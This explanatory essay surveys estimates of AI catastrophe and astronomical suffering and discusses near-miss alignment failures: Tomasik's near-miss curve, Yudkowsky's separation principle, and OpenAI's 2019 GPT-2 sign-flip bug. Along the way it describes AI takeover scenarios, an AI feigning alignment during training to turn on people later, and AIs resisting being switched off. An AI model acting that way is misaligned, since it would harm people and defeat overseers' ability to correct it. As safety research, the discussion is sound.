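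A score below 4 out of 10 is also far milder than what s-risk researchers fear. People in Afghanistan and Lebanon rated their lives below 4 on average in the early 2020s. And the question covers only humans, so it would miss a future in which people are content and trillions of digital minds suffer.

### Why "doom" is not an estimate of suffering

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method of training AI on people's ratings, published a more detailed set of guesses than most researchers give. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, meaning a world governed by AIs that don't share our values or care much about helping us. The chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI was 46%, which Christiano broke down as follows:

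- 22% for an AI takeover;
- 9% for most people dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war;
- 15% for other lasting failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

Christiano thought most people would die in only half of the takeovers, so the total chance of most people dying was 11% + 9% = 20%. The other 26% covers futures in which most people survive, at least at first, but which are permanently worse than they could have been. These futures need not be full of suffering. Christiano wrote that a takeover might not even lead to an objectively terrible future, and another commenter expected many humans to live reasonable lives after about half of takeovers.

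The probability of astronomical suffering would be 2.6% if one in ten of these survivable but ruined futures contains it, and 0.026% if one in a thousand does. Both estimates are consistent with every number Christiano gave. A reader asked Christiano how the dystopias divide between something like *1984* and maximally efficient torture, and an estimate of suffering would need that kind of figure.

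Even a good answer would leave out part of the risk, because astronomical suffering could also follow human extinction or occur while humanity flourishes. Gloor's 40-to-1 estimate groups mediocre futures with terrible ones.

Christiano's reason for expecting survivors is relevant to near misses, because he thought people's survival would depend mainly on AIs caring a little about humans. Such an AI might leave people in peace, or it might keep them alive in conditions they would hate. He did not estimate how often partial concern would turn out badly.

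Surveys of AI safety researchers have covered equally broad events. In Rob Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), 44 people estimated the chance that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 30%. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), 75 people estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, meaning either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The median was 10%. Both definitions include futures with astronomical suffering and futures with no one left to suffer.

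Newer figures are no more specific. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had put it at 10–25%, and Elon Musk had given about 20%. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thought it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, while the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy gave 99.99%. Axios noted that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Christiano's 46% is above Amodei's range, but Christiano's 20% for most people dying is within it.

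In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gave a personal estimate of more than 50% for the chance of disaster from AI. He later gave 10–20% and called such numbers a "wild guess". Yudkowsky and Soares, who quote the 2024 figure in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, object that a single number doesn't show why someone expects disaster. One person may think humanity can't prevent it, while another thinks humanity could but won't. An estimate of the chance that nearly aligned AI would cause astronomical suffering would have the same problem, because someone who says 1% could be assuming today's safety practices or a serious effort to avoid the worst errors.

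### Researchers who discuss suffering separately

Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page for their book, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, because it would consume the Earth for resources. They treat survival as a niche scenario and doubt that it would be pleasant. They compare it to drinking poison and being saved by a miracle cure that leaves the patient paralysed. They give no probability for suffering. Their argument implies that long captivity is unlikely for people alive today, but it doesn't establish whether an AI would create new minds or how it would treat them. Yudkowsky evidently took outcomes worse than extinction seriously in 2017, when he proposed keeping AI designs far from them.

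In a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, a reader asked whether most experts consider extinction far more likely than lasting suffering. An alignment writer replied that there was no consensus, but described "a common attitude" that s-risks are very unlikely compared with either extinction or successful alignment. The writer connected this attitude with an older view of AI as a machine that maximises a utility function. On that view, the plausible route to astronomical suffering was accidentally flipping the function's sign, and almost any other failure would kill everyone.

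The writer now thinks s-risks could arise in more ways, and more plausible ones. The chief worry is a superintelligent AI that obeys a sadistic person. The writer mentions theories that sociopaths are overrepresented among the powerful. The writer concedes that sociopaths need not be sadists, but argues that they lack the empathy that usually restrains sadism. Another worry is an AI that is very curious about humans and might be as interested in their suffering as in their enjoyment. The exchange ends with the reader asking for an order of magnitude, such as one in a thousand or one in a million.

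One person's impression of a common attitude is weak evidence of what researchers believe, though Legg's answer and Yudkowsky and Soares's view both fit it. The writer's main worry, an AI that obeys a sadist, isn't strictly a near miss, because that AI is working as intended. The curious AI is a better example if its makers hoped curiosity would lead it to value people.

The table lists these estimates, except the 2020 estimates of the chance of a sign error, which concern a single mechanism. The only entries about suffering alone are given in words rather than numbers.

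| Person or survey | Date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011 | Human extinction within about a year of human-level AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Legg | 2011 | Prolonged human suffering, given a badly made AI | "quite unlikely" |
| AI Impacts surveys, in Grace and colleagues | 2016, 2022, 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run impact on humanity, given high-level machine intelligence | Median 5% each time |
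| Survey of 524 researchers | 2019 | The same category | Median 2% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| Bensinger | 2021 | Future drastically less valuable because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | Median 30% |
| *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* | 2021 | Extinction or permanent, drastic loss of potential due to AI | Median 10% |
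| Forecasting Research Institute tournament | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Medians: AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI by 2100 | Medians: sceptics 0.12%, worried participants 20% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | 2023 | Extinction, halved population or well-being below 4/10 because of AI, within 1,000 years | Medians: sceptics 30%, worried participants 40% |
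| Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover | 22% |
| Christiano | 2023 | Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Christiano | 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
| Anonymous researcher, interviewed by AI Impacts | Undated | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 25% |
| The same researcher | Undated | Permanent human disempowerment caused by AI by 2100 | 85% |
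| Forecasters described by Epoch AI | 2024–25 | "Extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, given high-level machine intelligence | Over 10%, according to three-quarters of them |
| Hinton | 2024 | Existential threat from AI | More than 50% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | AI kills everyone, compared with keeping people alive | "overwhelmingly more likely" |
| Alignment writer on LessWrong | 2025 | S-risks, compared with extinction or successful alignment | Commonly thought very unlikely, but the writer sees more plausible routes |
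| Amodei, in Axios | Reported 2026 | Catastrophic outcome | 10–25% |
| Hinton, Musk and Yampolskiy, in Axios | Reported 2026 | "Doom", without a common definition | 10–20%, about 20% and 99.99% |
| LeCun, in Axios | Reported 2026 | "Doom" | Much less likely than a nuclear holocaust |

### Are such probabilities worth anything?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of existential risk from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count how often something happened in a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases. Insurers can do this for car accidents, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. The second is to deduce the probability from a theory. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids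 because they understand the physics and have records of thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.

That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's good record gives us little reason to trust it on rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. We therefore can't use someone's good record on elections to judge whether their 1% estimate for an s-risk should have been one in a million.

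The objection applies at least as strongly to near misses. Factory farming is a precedent for large-scale suffering, and OpenAI's reversed language model is a precedent for the error, but nobody has seen a powerful AI act on nearly correct values. Even forecasts of extinction, a better-studied risk, vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero. The wording of a question can matter even more. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, rewording a question about existential risk once changed the estimates by a factor of 750,000.

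Defenders of numerical estimates reply that some decisions require them. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) argue in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* that estimates are needed to set priorities and to weigh one risk against another. Someone who thinks alignment research lowers the risk of extinction but raises the risk of a near miss must weigh the two. Leaving out the near-miss risk because nobody can estimate it has the same effect as setting it to zero.

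Numerical estimates of risk can be very unreliable. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and found no single best method for making them. In one case, researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research, and their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if forecasts are unreliable, they can't be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk levels and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The reader thought such policies should also work if the risk is high.

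Narayanan and Kapoor aim their objection at governments, which owe the public a justification before restricting people's freedom. They accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers, which would include a charity choosing between research projects. A rough range is often enough for such a charity. If a safeguard against sign errors is cheap and has no serious side effects, it could be worth funding whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%. The charity would need a better estimate before funding work that reduces one risk by increasing another.

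Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing one another's reasons. A Delphi study of near misses would need separate questions about how likely a near miss is and how likely one would be to cause astronomical suffering.

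## Are almost-right values more dangerous than unrelated ones?

No survey has asked whether a nearly aligned AI would cause more suffering than a paperclip maximiser. The case for thinking so is an argument in four steps:

1. An AI with almost human values has a reason to create minds, or at least to keep them alive.
2. An AI with unrelated values has much less reason to do either.
3. Some errors in an AI's values would make those minds' lives bad.
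4. The suffering from such errors would exceed what an AI with unrelated values causes as a by-product.

In the near-miss essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives a human example with the same structure. Anthony, an animal advocate, persuades Briana to care about animals, hoping that she will help to protect them and their habitats. Briana comes to care deeply about their suffering, notices how much of it there is in the wild, and campaigns to reduce the wilderness itself, which horrifies Anthony. If she had taken up stamp collecting instead, nothing would have gone wrong from his point of view. The analogy understates the danger of an AI with unrelated values, because a paperclip maximiser, unlike a stamp collector, would use up the Earth.

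### Would a nearly aligned AI create more minds?

An AI can care about minds without wanting more of them. Under negative utilitarianism, the view that only suffering counts, filling galaxies with happy creatures has no value. Tomasik thinks this view would best avoid the MisconfiguredMinds scenario, in which an AI mass-produces minds based on a slightly wrong idea of happiness. Classical utilitarianism, which also counts happiness, would probably lead an AI to do this. The difference disappears if the AI's goal is reversed, because both views rank the same outcome as worst. Most people value happy lives, so an AI with almost human values would probably want a large population.

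The amount of suffering would depend partly on which minds the AI values. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and a cow's about 3 billion, so by Tomasik's crude calculation an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Minds that don't need biological bodies might take even less. If people taught an AI to value cows or digital minds, it might create far more minds than an AI that valued only humans, and a mistake about what makes a mind happy would affect all of them.

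Some near misses would cause little suffering. An AI that misunderstood sentience might create hardly any sentient minds, for example by filling space with machines that smile but feel nothing. Tomasik suspects that many near misses would be like this. Such futures might even contain less suffering than one under a fully aligned AI, because human values are not purely kind.

### How much suffering would unrelated values cause?

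A paperclip maximiser wouldn't want minds for their own sake, but it might find them useful. More resources help with almost any ambitious goal, so Gloor expects such an AI to spread through space and build enormous numbers of computers and machines. It might run robot overseers and scientists, use smaller agents inside its own control systems, and simulate the history of evolution in detail for research. If any of these could suffer, an AI with no concern for suffering would accept it for even the slightest gain.

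Gloor expects futures under unaligned AI to contain vast amounts of both happiness and suffering because so much goal-directed activity would be going on. People disagree about whether simulations can feel anything, but Gloor argues that with stakes this large, even a 5% chance that they can would add a great deal to the expected suffering.

Commenters on *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, a post by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, disagreed about whether minds that matter morally would arise without anyone aiming for them. One guessed that they wouldn't, unless training is much closer to evolution than expected. Another replied that if AIs compete for scarce resources, they will be undergoing something very like evolution, and that many of their computations would have the structure of an agent, which might be enough to give them some moral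 weight.

The first commenter doubted that competition would produce feelings so late in the process. Pain helps an animal survive, but an AI with general intelligence can work out that it needs to survive, and it can rewrite its own program. Showing emotions to others also wouldn't be much use once humans were gone. The commenter added that failing at an aim doesn't have to hurt, since people sometimes try something on a whim, fail, and don't mind. The commenter accepted that AIs could come to matter morally, but saw no positive reason to expect it.

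Without a theory of consciousness, we can't settle whether a paperclip maximiser's worker programs would feel anything. If they feel nothing, the maximiser causes almost no suffering after it has killed everyone, and any near miss with a large population of miserable minds is worse. If they can suffer, the maximiser may itself cause astronomical suffering. Doubts about whether digital minds can feel apply less to near misses, because an AI that wants happy minds has a reason to choose designs that can feel, whereas a paperclip maximiser would produce feelings only by accident.

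A nearly aligned AI might at least avoid creating the most extreme agony. Tomasik points out that a paperclip maximiser would simulate unbearable pain if doing so was useful. Nearly aligned values can therefore prevent some incidental suffering while causing suffering of other kinds, so it isn't obvious that they lead to more suffering in total than unrelated values would.

This is one reason to take seriously Gloor's judgement that the vast majority of flawed outcomes would contain no more suffering than a typical unaligned one. But near misses could still be worse on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI with unrelated values causes one unit of suffering. Suppose also that 99.9% of near misses cause half a unit, because the AI has some compassion, and that 0.1% cause a thousand units, because the AI seeks suffering. The average near miss then causes

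0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1,000 ≈ 1.5 units.

Almost every near miss in this example is better than the paperclip maximiser, but the average near miss is 50% worse. If only 0.01% of near misses were terrible, the average would be 0.6 units, and near misses would be safer than the paperclip maximiser. The two are equally bad on average when about one near miss in 2,000 is terrible. People who agree about typical near misses can therefore disagree about the average because they give different estimates of a very small probability, chiefly the probability of a reversed goal.

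### Tomasik's curve

Better alignment research makes unrelated values less likely, but it may make near misses more likely for a while. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, on which a government collects nothing at a tax rate of 0%, nothing at 100%, because nobody would bother to earn taxable income, and the most somewhere in between. In Tomasik's version, the risk of a near miss rises and then falls as alignment research increases. The risk is basically zero with no research, because the AI isn't aimed at human values at all, and zero again with perfect research, because the AI is fully aligned.

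There is some risk between these extremes, so it must peak somewhere between them. If there is only one peak, more research raises near-miss risk until we reach it and lowers the risk afterward. We can't tell from the two endpoints where the maximum is, how high it is, or whether there are several peaks.

A toy model shows how the chance of a near miss could depend on alignment research. Let r be the level of research, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect research. Suppose that an AI's values end up close to human ones with probability r, and that values this close are exactly right with probability r. The probability of a near miss, where the values are close but not exactly right, is then r(1 − r). This is zero at both ends and peaks at 25% when r = 0.5. The curve covers only near-miss risk.

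Now count one unit of suffering for an AI with unrelated values, k units for an average near miss, and none for a fully aligned AI. The expected suffering is

(1 − r) + k × r(1 − r) = (1 − r)(1 + kr).

If k is 1 or less, so that near misses are no worse on average than unrelated values, more research always reduces expected suffering, even while near misses become more common. If k is 2, expected suffering rises until r = 0.25 and then falls, while near-miss risk keeps rising until r = 0.5. However large k is, expected suffering starts to fall before near-miss risk does, because research also makes unrelated values less likely. The model is far too simple for forecasting, and it assumes that a fully aligned AI causes no suffering, which Tomasik doubts. But it shows that being on the rising part of Tomasik's curve isn't enough to conclude that alignment research is harmful.

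An AI safety researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether we are likely to build an AI whose values are unrelated to ours. The researcher compared alignment to throwing a dart. The bullseye is an aligned AI, some other parts of the board are terrible near misses, and missing the board means an AI with unrelated values, such as a paperclip maximiser. Everyone who builds an AI wants it to do roughly what they intend, and the researcher expected the obvious techniques to be good enough to hit the board even if no safety researchers existed. If so, better aim would mostly move the dart closer to the bullseye.

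The researcher warned that this depends on the type of AI. Some people expect training to produce systems with essentially random goals despite reasonable efforts to prevent it, and those systems wouldn't have almost-right values. The other participant objected that closeness to human values is a matter of degree. If moving an AI's values closer to ours increases the risk when they are very different, it isn't clear why it should stop doing so when they are similar. An AI that shares more of our values may also want more sentient minds to exist, and others may have more reason to threaten it.

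Tomasik thinks that people who worry about near misses can probably achieve more by supporting research on how to avoid them than by trying to increase or decrease the total amount of alignment research. One example Tomasik gives is Yudkowsky's principle of separation from hyperexistential risk.

### Keeping AI designs away from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky's principle is to keep AI designs far from any that lead to outcomes worse than death. It depends on two claims that are easy to confuse.

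An AI with values unrelated to ours is unlikely to cause astronomical suffering, partly because it would have to steer towards very particular states of the world to keep people alive in torment. With most simple goals, it would instead rearrange the universe in a way that kills us. Yudkowsky says it seems that unrelated values are unlikely to lead to such suffering, and adds "we sure hope so".

The other claim is that a full description of human values is close to that target. Such a description also identifies the worst outcome, and a small error could make that outcome the AI's goal.

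The two claims are compatible. Few possible goals would lead an AI to cause astronomical suffering, so it is unlikely to acquire one by accident, but the chance is higher if its design already specifies what such an outcome would be. Yudkowsky thinks it would take bad luck even then, but he wants to avoid such designs because the harm would be so great.

Developers can't prevent extinction the same way, by choosing a design far from the ones that would cause it. Any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if someone removed its internal limits, so every useful design is close to a disastrous one. Developers instead have to prevent the errors that lead from one to the other. Yudkowsky compares this to a calculator that adds 17 and 17. Its design is very close to that of a calculator that gets −34, but nobody worries about that. Outcomes worse than death are a narrower class,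 so developers may be able to choose a design that isn't near them.

The principle is aimed at outcomes that an AI would seek or that others would threaten it with. It applies less directly to MisconfiguredMinds, because an AI can make unhappy minds by mistake without any description of the worst possible life. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from such mistakes has less reason to rely on separation alone.

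### Leaving out the full description

Yudkowsky's main remedy is to have an early AI carry out limited tasks for its operators and avoid all large side effects except those they have approved, rather than give it complete human values. The AI would then avoid terrible side effects without needing to know which are the most terrible. If its goal were reversed, it would have no information about what people consider worse than death, so the result should be no worse than a universe of paperclips. An AI with such a limited job also wouldn't set out to fill the galaxies with happy minds, so the remedy would help against MisconfiguredMinds too.

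Replacing the description of human values with an instruction to learn them wouldn't be enough, because once the AI had learned them all, it would have the same dangerous information. Yudkowsky suggests that people could train an AI on examples in which death and anything worse than death get the same label, "bad". The AI would learn to avoid both without learning to tell them apart. But if it had to choose between them, it would have no reason to prefer a quick death to endless torture.

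Current language models don't meet this standard. They learn from huge amounts of human writing, much of which describes what people dread. Developers can still avoid giving an AI a full account of human values as its goal, but keeping information about those values out of the system altogether is much harder.

Gloor supported a similar approach in 2018. The first powerful AI could have a small impact on the world and work to make it more stable and prevent arms races, which would give people more time to decide what to do next. It wouldn't need a full specification of human values to do this. The approach gives up some of the benefits of a fully aligned AI, at least for a time, but people can support it without believing that near misses are likely.

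Yudkowsky also considers an easier trick, which is to add a decoy to the AI's goal. Developers would give the AI the goal V + W, where V is the formula for human values and W assigns the lowest possible value to writing a certain long, meaningless number on a piece of paper. If the sign of the whole goal then flipped, the AI would fill the universe with pieces of paper that have this number on them, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips. Anyone trying to extort something from the AI would also threaten to write the number rather than to torture.

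The trick fails because the AI can reason about its own goal. Without W, nobody would have a reason to write that number on paper, so the easiest way to prevent the supposed disaster is to remove W. When the AI designs its successor, it will keep V and leave out W, and the decoy will be gone just when the AI has become more powerful.

A possible fix is to choose an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway, so the AI couldn't prevent it by deleting W. Developers would also have to weight W so that the AI made only a small effort to prevent the event, rather than neglecting everything else. Yudkowsky says the deeper solution is to leave out the description of human values.

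### If humanity survives, is a near miss the likely reason?

In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls human extinction the default outcome if governments don't halt AI development. That leaves open what to expect if humanity survives. A commenter on Barnes's post wrote that the default outcome without extinction is a near miss in which a single AI controls the world and there are "large amounts of suffering".

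The commenter said that alignment is finicky and that a deep pit surrounds the peak. The image comes from a 2017 LessWrong discussion, in which the peak stood for aligned AI, the pit for many near misses, and a flat plain around them for AIs that simply kill everyone. Gloor agreed there that the pit is extremely bad compared with anything that exists today, but thought that most of the suffering in it would be incidental.

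A second commenter under Barnes's post was sceptical and described two typical ways that attempts at alignment fail. In one, the AI pursues a stand-in for what people want, such as the reward signal it gets for satisfying a request. In the other, a process with its own, probably completely alien goals arises inside the AI and takes over. Either way, the usual result is a universe without people. The first commenter answered that these are cases of extinction, so they aren't evidence of what to expect if humanity survives.

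The sceptic replied with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. An aligned AI would certainly keep humanity alive, and a misaligned one probably wouldn't. Survival is therefore evidence that alignment succeeded. Let a be the probability of full alignment and m the probability of *survivable misalignment*, in which the AI's values are wrong but people survive. Among futures with survivors, the share with a misaligned AI is

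m / (a + m).

The result depends only on the ratio of m to a. The table works it out for several invented pairs of numbers.

| Full alignment (a) | Survivable misalignment (m) | Humanity survives | Misalignment, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 21% | about 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 11% | about 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.11% | about 91% |

If full alignment has a 20% chance and survivable misalignment has a 1% chance, the sceptic is clearly right. If the chances are 1% and 10%, misalignment is by far the more likely explanation of survival. Bayes' theorem can't settle the dispute without these two probabilities. The writer of a later reply in the thread identified them as the real disagreement, and thought full alignment extremely unlikely but saw quite a lot of room for AIs with partly wrong values that don't kill everyone.

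Both sides in effect appeal to the complexity of human values. The sceptic thinks a person is complicated to specify, so an AI with a flawed goal will rarely keep people around. The first commenter thinks a good life has many ingredients, and a life missing even one or two of them is bad. On that view, an AI could learn enough to keep people alive and still deprive them of something essential. Both could be true, in which case survivable misalignment and full alignment are both rare, and the ratio between them could still be almost anything.

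A high share of misalignment among the outcomes that people survive also doesn't mean that the overall danger is large. That share is 91% in both of the last two rows of the table, but the probability of survivable misalignment is 10% in one and 0.1% in the other. Someone who is almost certain that AI will kill everyone could agree with the first commenter about the share and still think survivable misalignment is very unlikely.

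### Survival without astronomical suffering

Misalignment that humanity survives need not involve much suffering. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives one example of an existential catastrophe in which an AI takes power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves people as we have conserved giant pandas. Those people might live quite comfortably, though the future would still be a catastrophe compared with what humanity could have achieved.

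Concluding that a future with survivors will probably contain astronomical suffering also requires an estimate of the share of survivable misalignments that lead to it, which neither commenter gave. In the table's most favourable case for that conclusion, 91% of futures with survivors have a misaligned AI. If a tenth of the futures with a misaligned AI contained astronomical suffering, the chance of such suffering given survival would be about 9%. That share would have to be at least 55% for astronomical suffering to be more likely than not, unless fully aligned AIs also caused some of it.

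The Bayesian argument also leaves out near misses in which no humans survive, such as an AI replacing people with minds it designs and then getting their happiness wrong.

### An AI that serves a powerful few

In 2026 another LessWrong commenter described a different near miss, in which powerful people align an AI with themselves and use it to rule everyone else forever. The commenter thought this was becoming more likely by the day, and that near misses at alignment would typically leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. They criticised Bostrom for considering only three outcomes: ordinary life, greatly extended lives, and death for everyone.

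Others replied that machines would do every job better than people, so there would be no economic reason for servitude. One commenter expected most powerful people to be selfish rather than sadistic, and happy to help the poor if it cost them almost nothing. They imagined a single ruler giving everyone eternal life in luxury and brainwashing them to be grateful, and thought this might still be better than a world with death and disease. The first commenter answered that the powerful want to feel dominant as well as rich, and that history has many ugly examples of this.

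Another writer on the site sided with the optimists, arguing that if an obedient AI lets a ruler help everyone while giving up almost nothing, the ruler needs only to be slightly more inclined to help than to harm. Barnes's post gives a reason to worry about relying on one person's inclinations, which is that society now reflects the wishes of many people, whose combined values are more moderate and more reliably kind than a random individual's. Society would lose that protection if AI let a single sociopath have their way.

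Tomasik thinks changes in human values are somewhat dangerous, though perhaps less so than errors in an AI's values. He reasons that human brains are alike and that basic instincts would keep most people from wanting as much suffering as physically possible. But he notes that for thousands of years many Christians and Muslims have believed that most of humanity deserves eternal torture.

Rule by a powerful few is a near miss only in a loose sense, as is Gloor's example of fundamentalists who build an AI to punish sinners. Such rule would cause astronomical suffering only if the oppression lasted an extremely long time or extended to far more minds than are alive today. Someone who thinks such rule is the most likely near miss should therefore worry mainly about who controls AI, and could still believe that technical errors in an AI's values hardly ever lead to astronomical suffering.

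## How likely is an AI that pursues the reverse of what was intended?

Whether near misses are worse on average than AIs with unrelated values depends largely on how many of the near misses have a reversed goal. Nobody has seen a powerful AI with such a goal, but in 2019 OpenAI accidentally gave one to a small language model.

### The GPT-2 bug

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people preferred. GPT-2 had already learned from web pages and books to produce fluent text. In one task, it had to continue a passage from a book in a "positive and happy" way. People picked the best of four continuations at a time, and a second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict their choices. The reward model gave each continuation a score, r, and training made GPT-2 more likely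 to produce high-scoring continuations.

A high score doesn't guarantee readable text. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model only to please an automatic sentiment classifier, it wrote things like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the classifier rated this gibberish 99.97% positive. They therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model's writing:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

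Here π is the probability the model being trained gives to a continuation, ρ is the probability the original model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model being trained often writes something the original would almost never write, π/ρ is large and so is the penalty.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. This is easiest to follow if the first flip applied to all of R, including the penalty, and the second flip restored the penalty's original sign. The formula then gives four combinations.

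| Whole reward flipped? | Penalty flipped? | Training maximises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | r − penalty | Fluent text that people like |
| Yes | No | −r + penalty | Gibberish |
| No | Yes | r + penalty | Gibberish |
| Yes | Yes | −r − penalty | Fluent text that people rate as badly as possible |

In the two middle rows, the model gets more reward the further it moves from natural language, so it learns to write nonsense. The last row is the only one where the model has a reversed aim and can still write coherently.

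Ziegler and colleagues also give a formula for the ideal result of correct training, in which each continuation's probability is proportional to ρ × e^(r/β). With both flips, this becomes ρ × e^(−r/β). Suppose two continuations were equally likely before training, one scores +1 and the other −1, and β is 0.5. Correct training would make the better one about 55 times as likely as the worse one, and the bug would reverse that ratio. Nonsense stays rare in both cases because ρ is tiny for it.

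The people rating the text were told to rate sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive, so the reversed model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only afterwards. They suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line, would have let any rater halt the training.

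The fluent, reversed model required two sign errors. If each had an independent 1% chance, both would occur once in 10,000 times, but a single bug caused both. Multiplying the probabilities of mistakes as if they were independent can therefore give an estimate that is far too low.

The result, which OpenAI called "maximally bad output", was maximally bad only by the standard of the rating instructions. People consider many things far worse than an obscene paragraph. The reward model had learned which short continuations people found cheerful, so reversing it reversed only that preference. For a sign flip to produce the future in Tomasik's SignFlip example, the original goal would have to describe human values in general.

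### The 2020 estimates

In 2020, someone who had read OpenAI's account asked on LessWrong whether a similar bug could make a powerful AI cause something worse than extinction. They had previously thought this would take a kind of "negative miracle". The thread, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, contains some of the few numerical estimates for any kind of near miss.

One participant put the probability near zero because everything about the AI would have to be almost perfect except for one bit. An AI with a reversed but inaccurate account of human values would just use people as fuel and building material. The questioner replied that GPT-2 seemed to be a case of this error. The participant answered that GPT-2 was far from perfect. A successor would probably become dangerous by writing computer programs and improving itself, but with its reward reversed, it would write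 useless code.

The requirement for near-perfection is less demanding than it sounds, because developers try to get everything right, and one late mistake in an otherwise successful project wouldn't be a strange coincidence. But the participant's point about accuracy still holds.

A machine-learning researcher in the thread gave a different reason for optimism, that people would notice the problem and turn the AI off, "as OpenAI did in fact do". The comparison isn't quite right, since OpenAI's researchers discovered the problem only after the run had ended. The bug did no harm even though nobody intervened in time, because GPT-2 was weak.

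The researcher estimated a probability of under one in a million that such an AI would kill everyone before anyone noticed something wrong. Another participant initially estimated about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, but said the researcher's argument had lowered this to roughly 1 in 30,000.

These estimates measure different things. The researcher assumed that the error had already happened and that the AI knew nothing before training began. The other participant estimated the chance of the whole catastrophe, including the chance of the error. If the chance of training a powerful AI from scratch on a reversed objective were 1%, the researcher's figure would imply an overall risk of less than 1 in 100 million, which is over 3,000 times lower than 1 in 30,000. The researcher's figure is also the chance that everyone is killed, which need not involve astronomical suffering.

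### Why the estimates differed

The researcher's main argument was that the error would be visible early. An AI that learns everything from scratch is incompetent at first, so it would behave badly long before it could resist being switched off. Most likely it wouldn't learn anything useful, as had happened many times when the researcher made this mistake. The questioner wondered whether the AI might pretend to be aligned during training and turn on people later. The researcher thought this unlikely because an AI needs time to learn how to deceive. A reversed reward also favours bad behaviour, so an AI that behaved well to hide the error would receive a low reward, and further training would push it back towards behaving badly openly.

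This reassurance depends on the AI acquiring its abilities and its goal together. The researcher allowed that the bug "seems possible" if developers first built an AI that understood the world and then gave it a goal, written as a program, that it took literally. But the researcher seriously doubted that AI would work like this, and added that if it did, developers would have the more general problem of specifying any goal correctly. The doubt predates the thread. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah thought that future AI systems probably wouldn't divide neatly into an objective and a model of the world.

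Language models don't fit either description. GPT-2 could already write when OpenAI began training it on the reversed reward, so the training only had to change what it wrote, and there was no early period of incompetence. GPT-2 also had no literal goal that someone could insert or remove. The researcher's argument is therefore weaker for models trained in stages like this than for an AI trained from scratch. Even so, GPT-2's change was quick and would have been obvious to anyone watching.

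The participant who settled on 1 in 30,000 still worried that AI might learn faster than people expect, that the people in charge might be grossly negligent, or that there might be no period in which the AI is misaligned but too weak to be dangerous. They also worried that an unlucky coincidence could stop people from noticing or correcting the error. The questioner added that developers in an arms race might not spend enough time on safety.

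In a related discussion on LessWrong, commenters considered errors that occur after an AI is in use. For example, a programmer might change the meaning of a setting in a database without updating every program that reads it, so that an AI that is still learning starts to minimise what it was supposed to maximise. This AI would already be capable when the error occurred. The person who had asked about GPT-2 came to see this as the greater danger, because they thought testing would probably catch a bug as obvious as a reversed goal.

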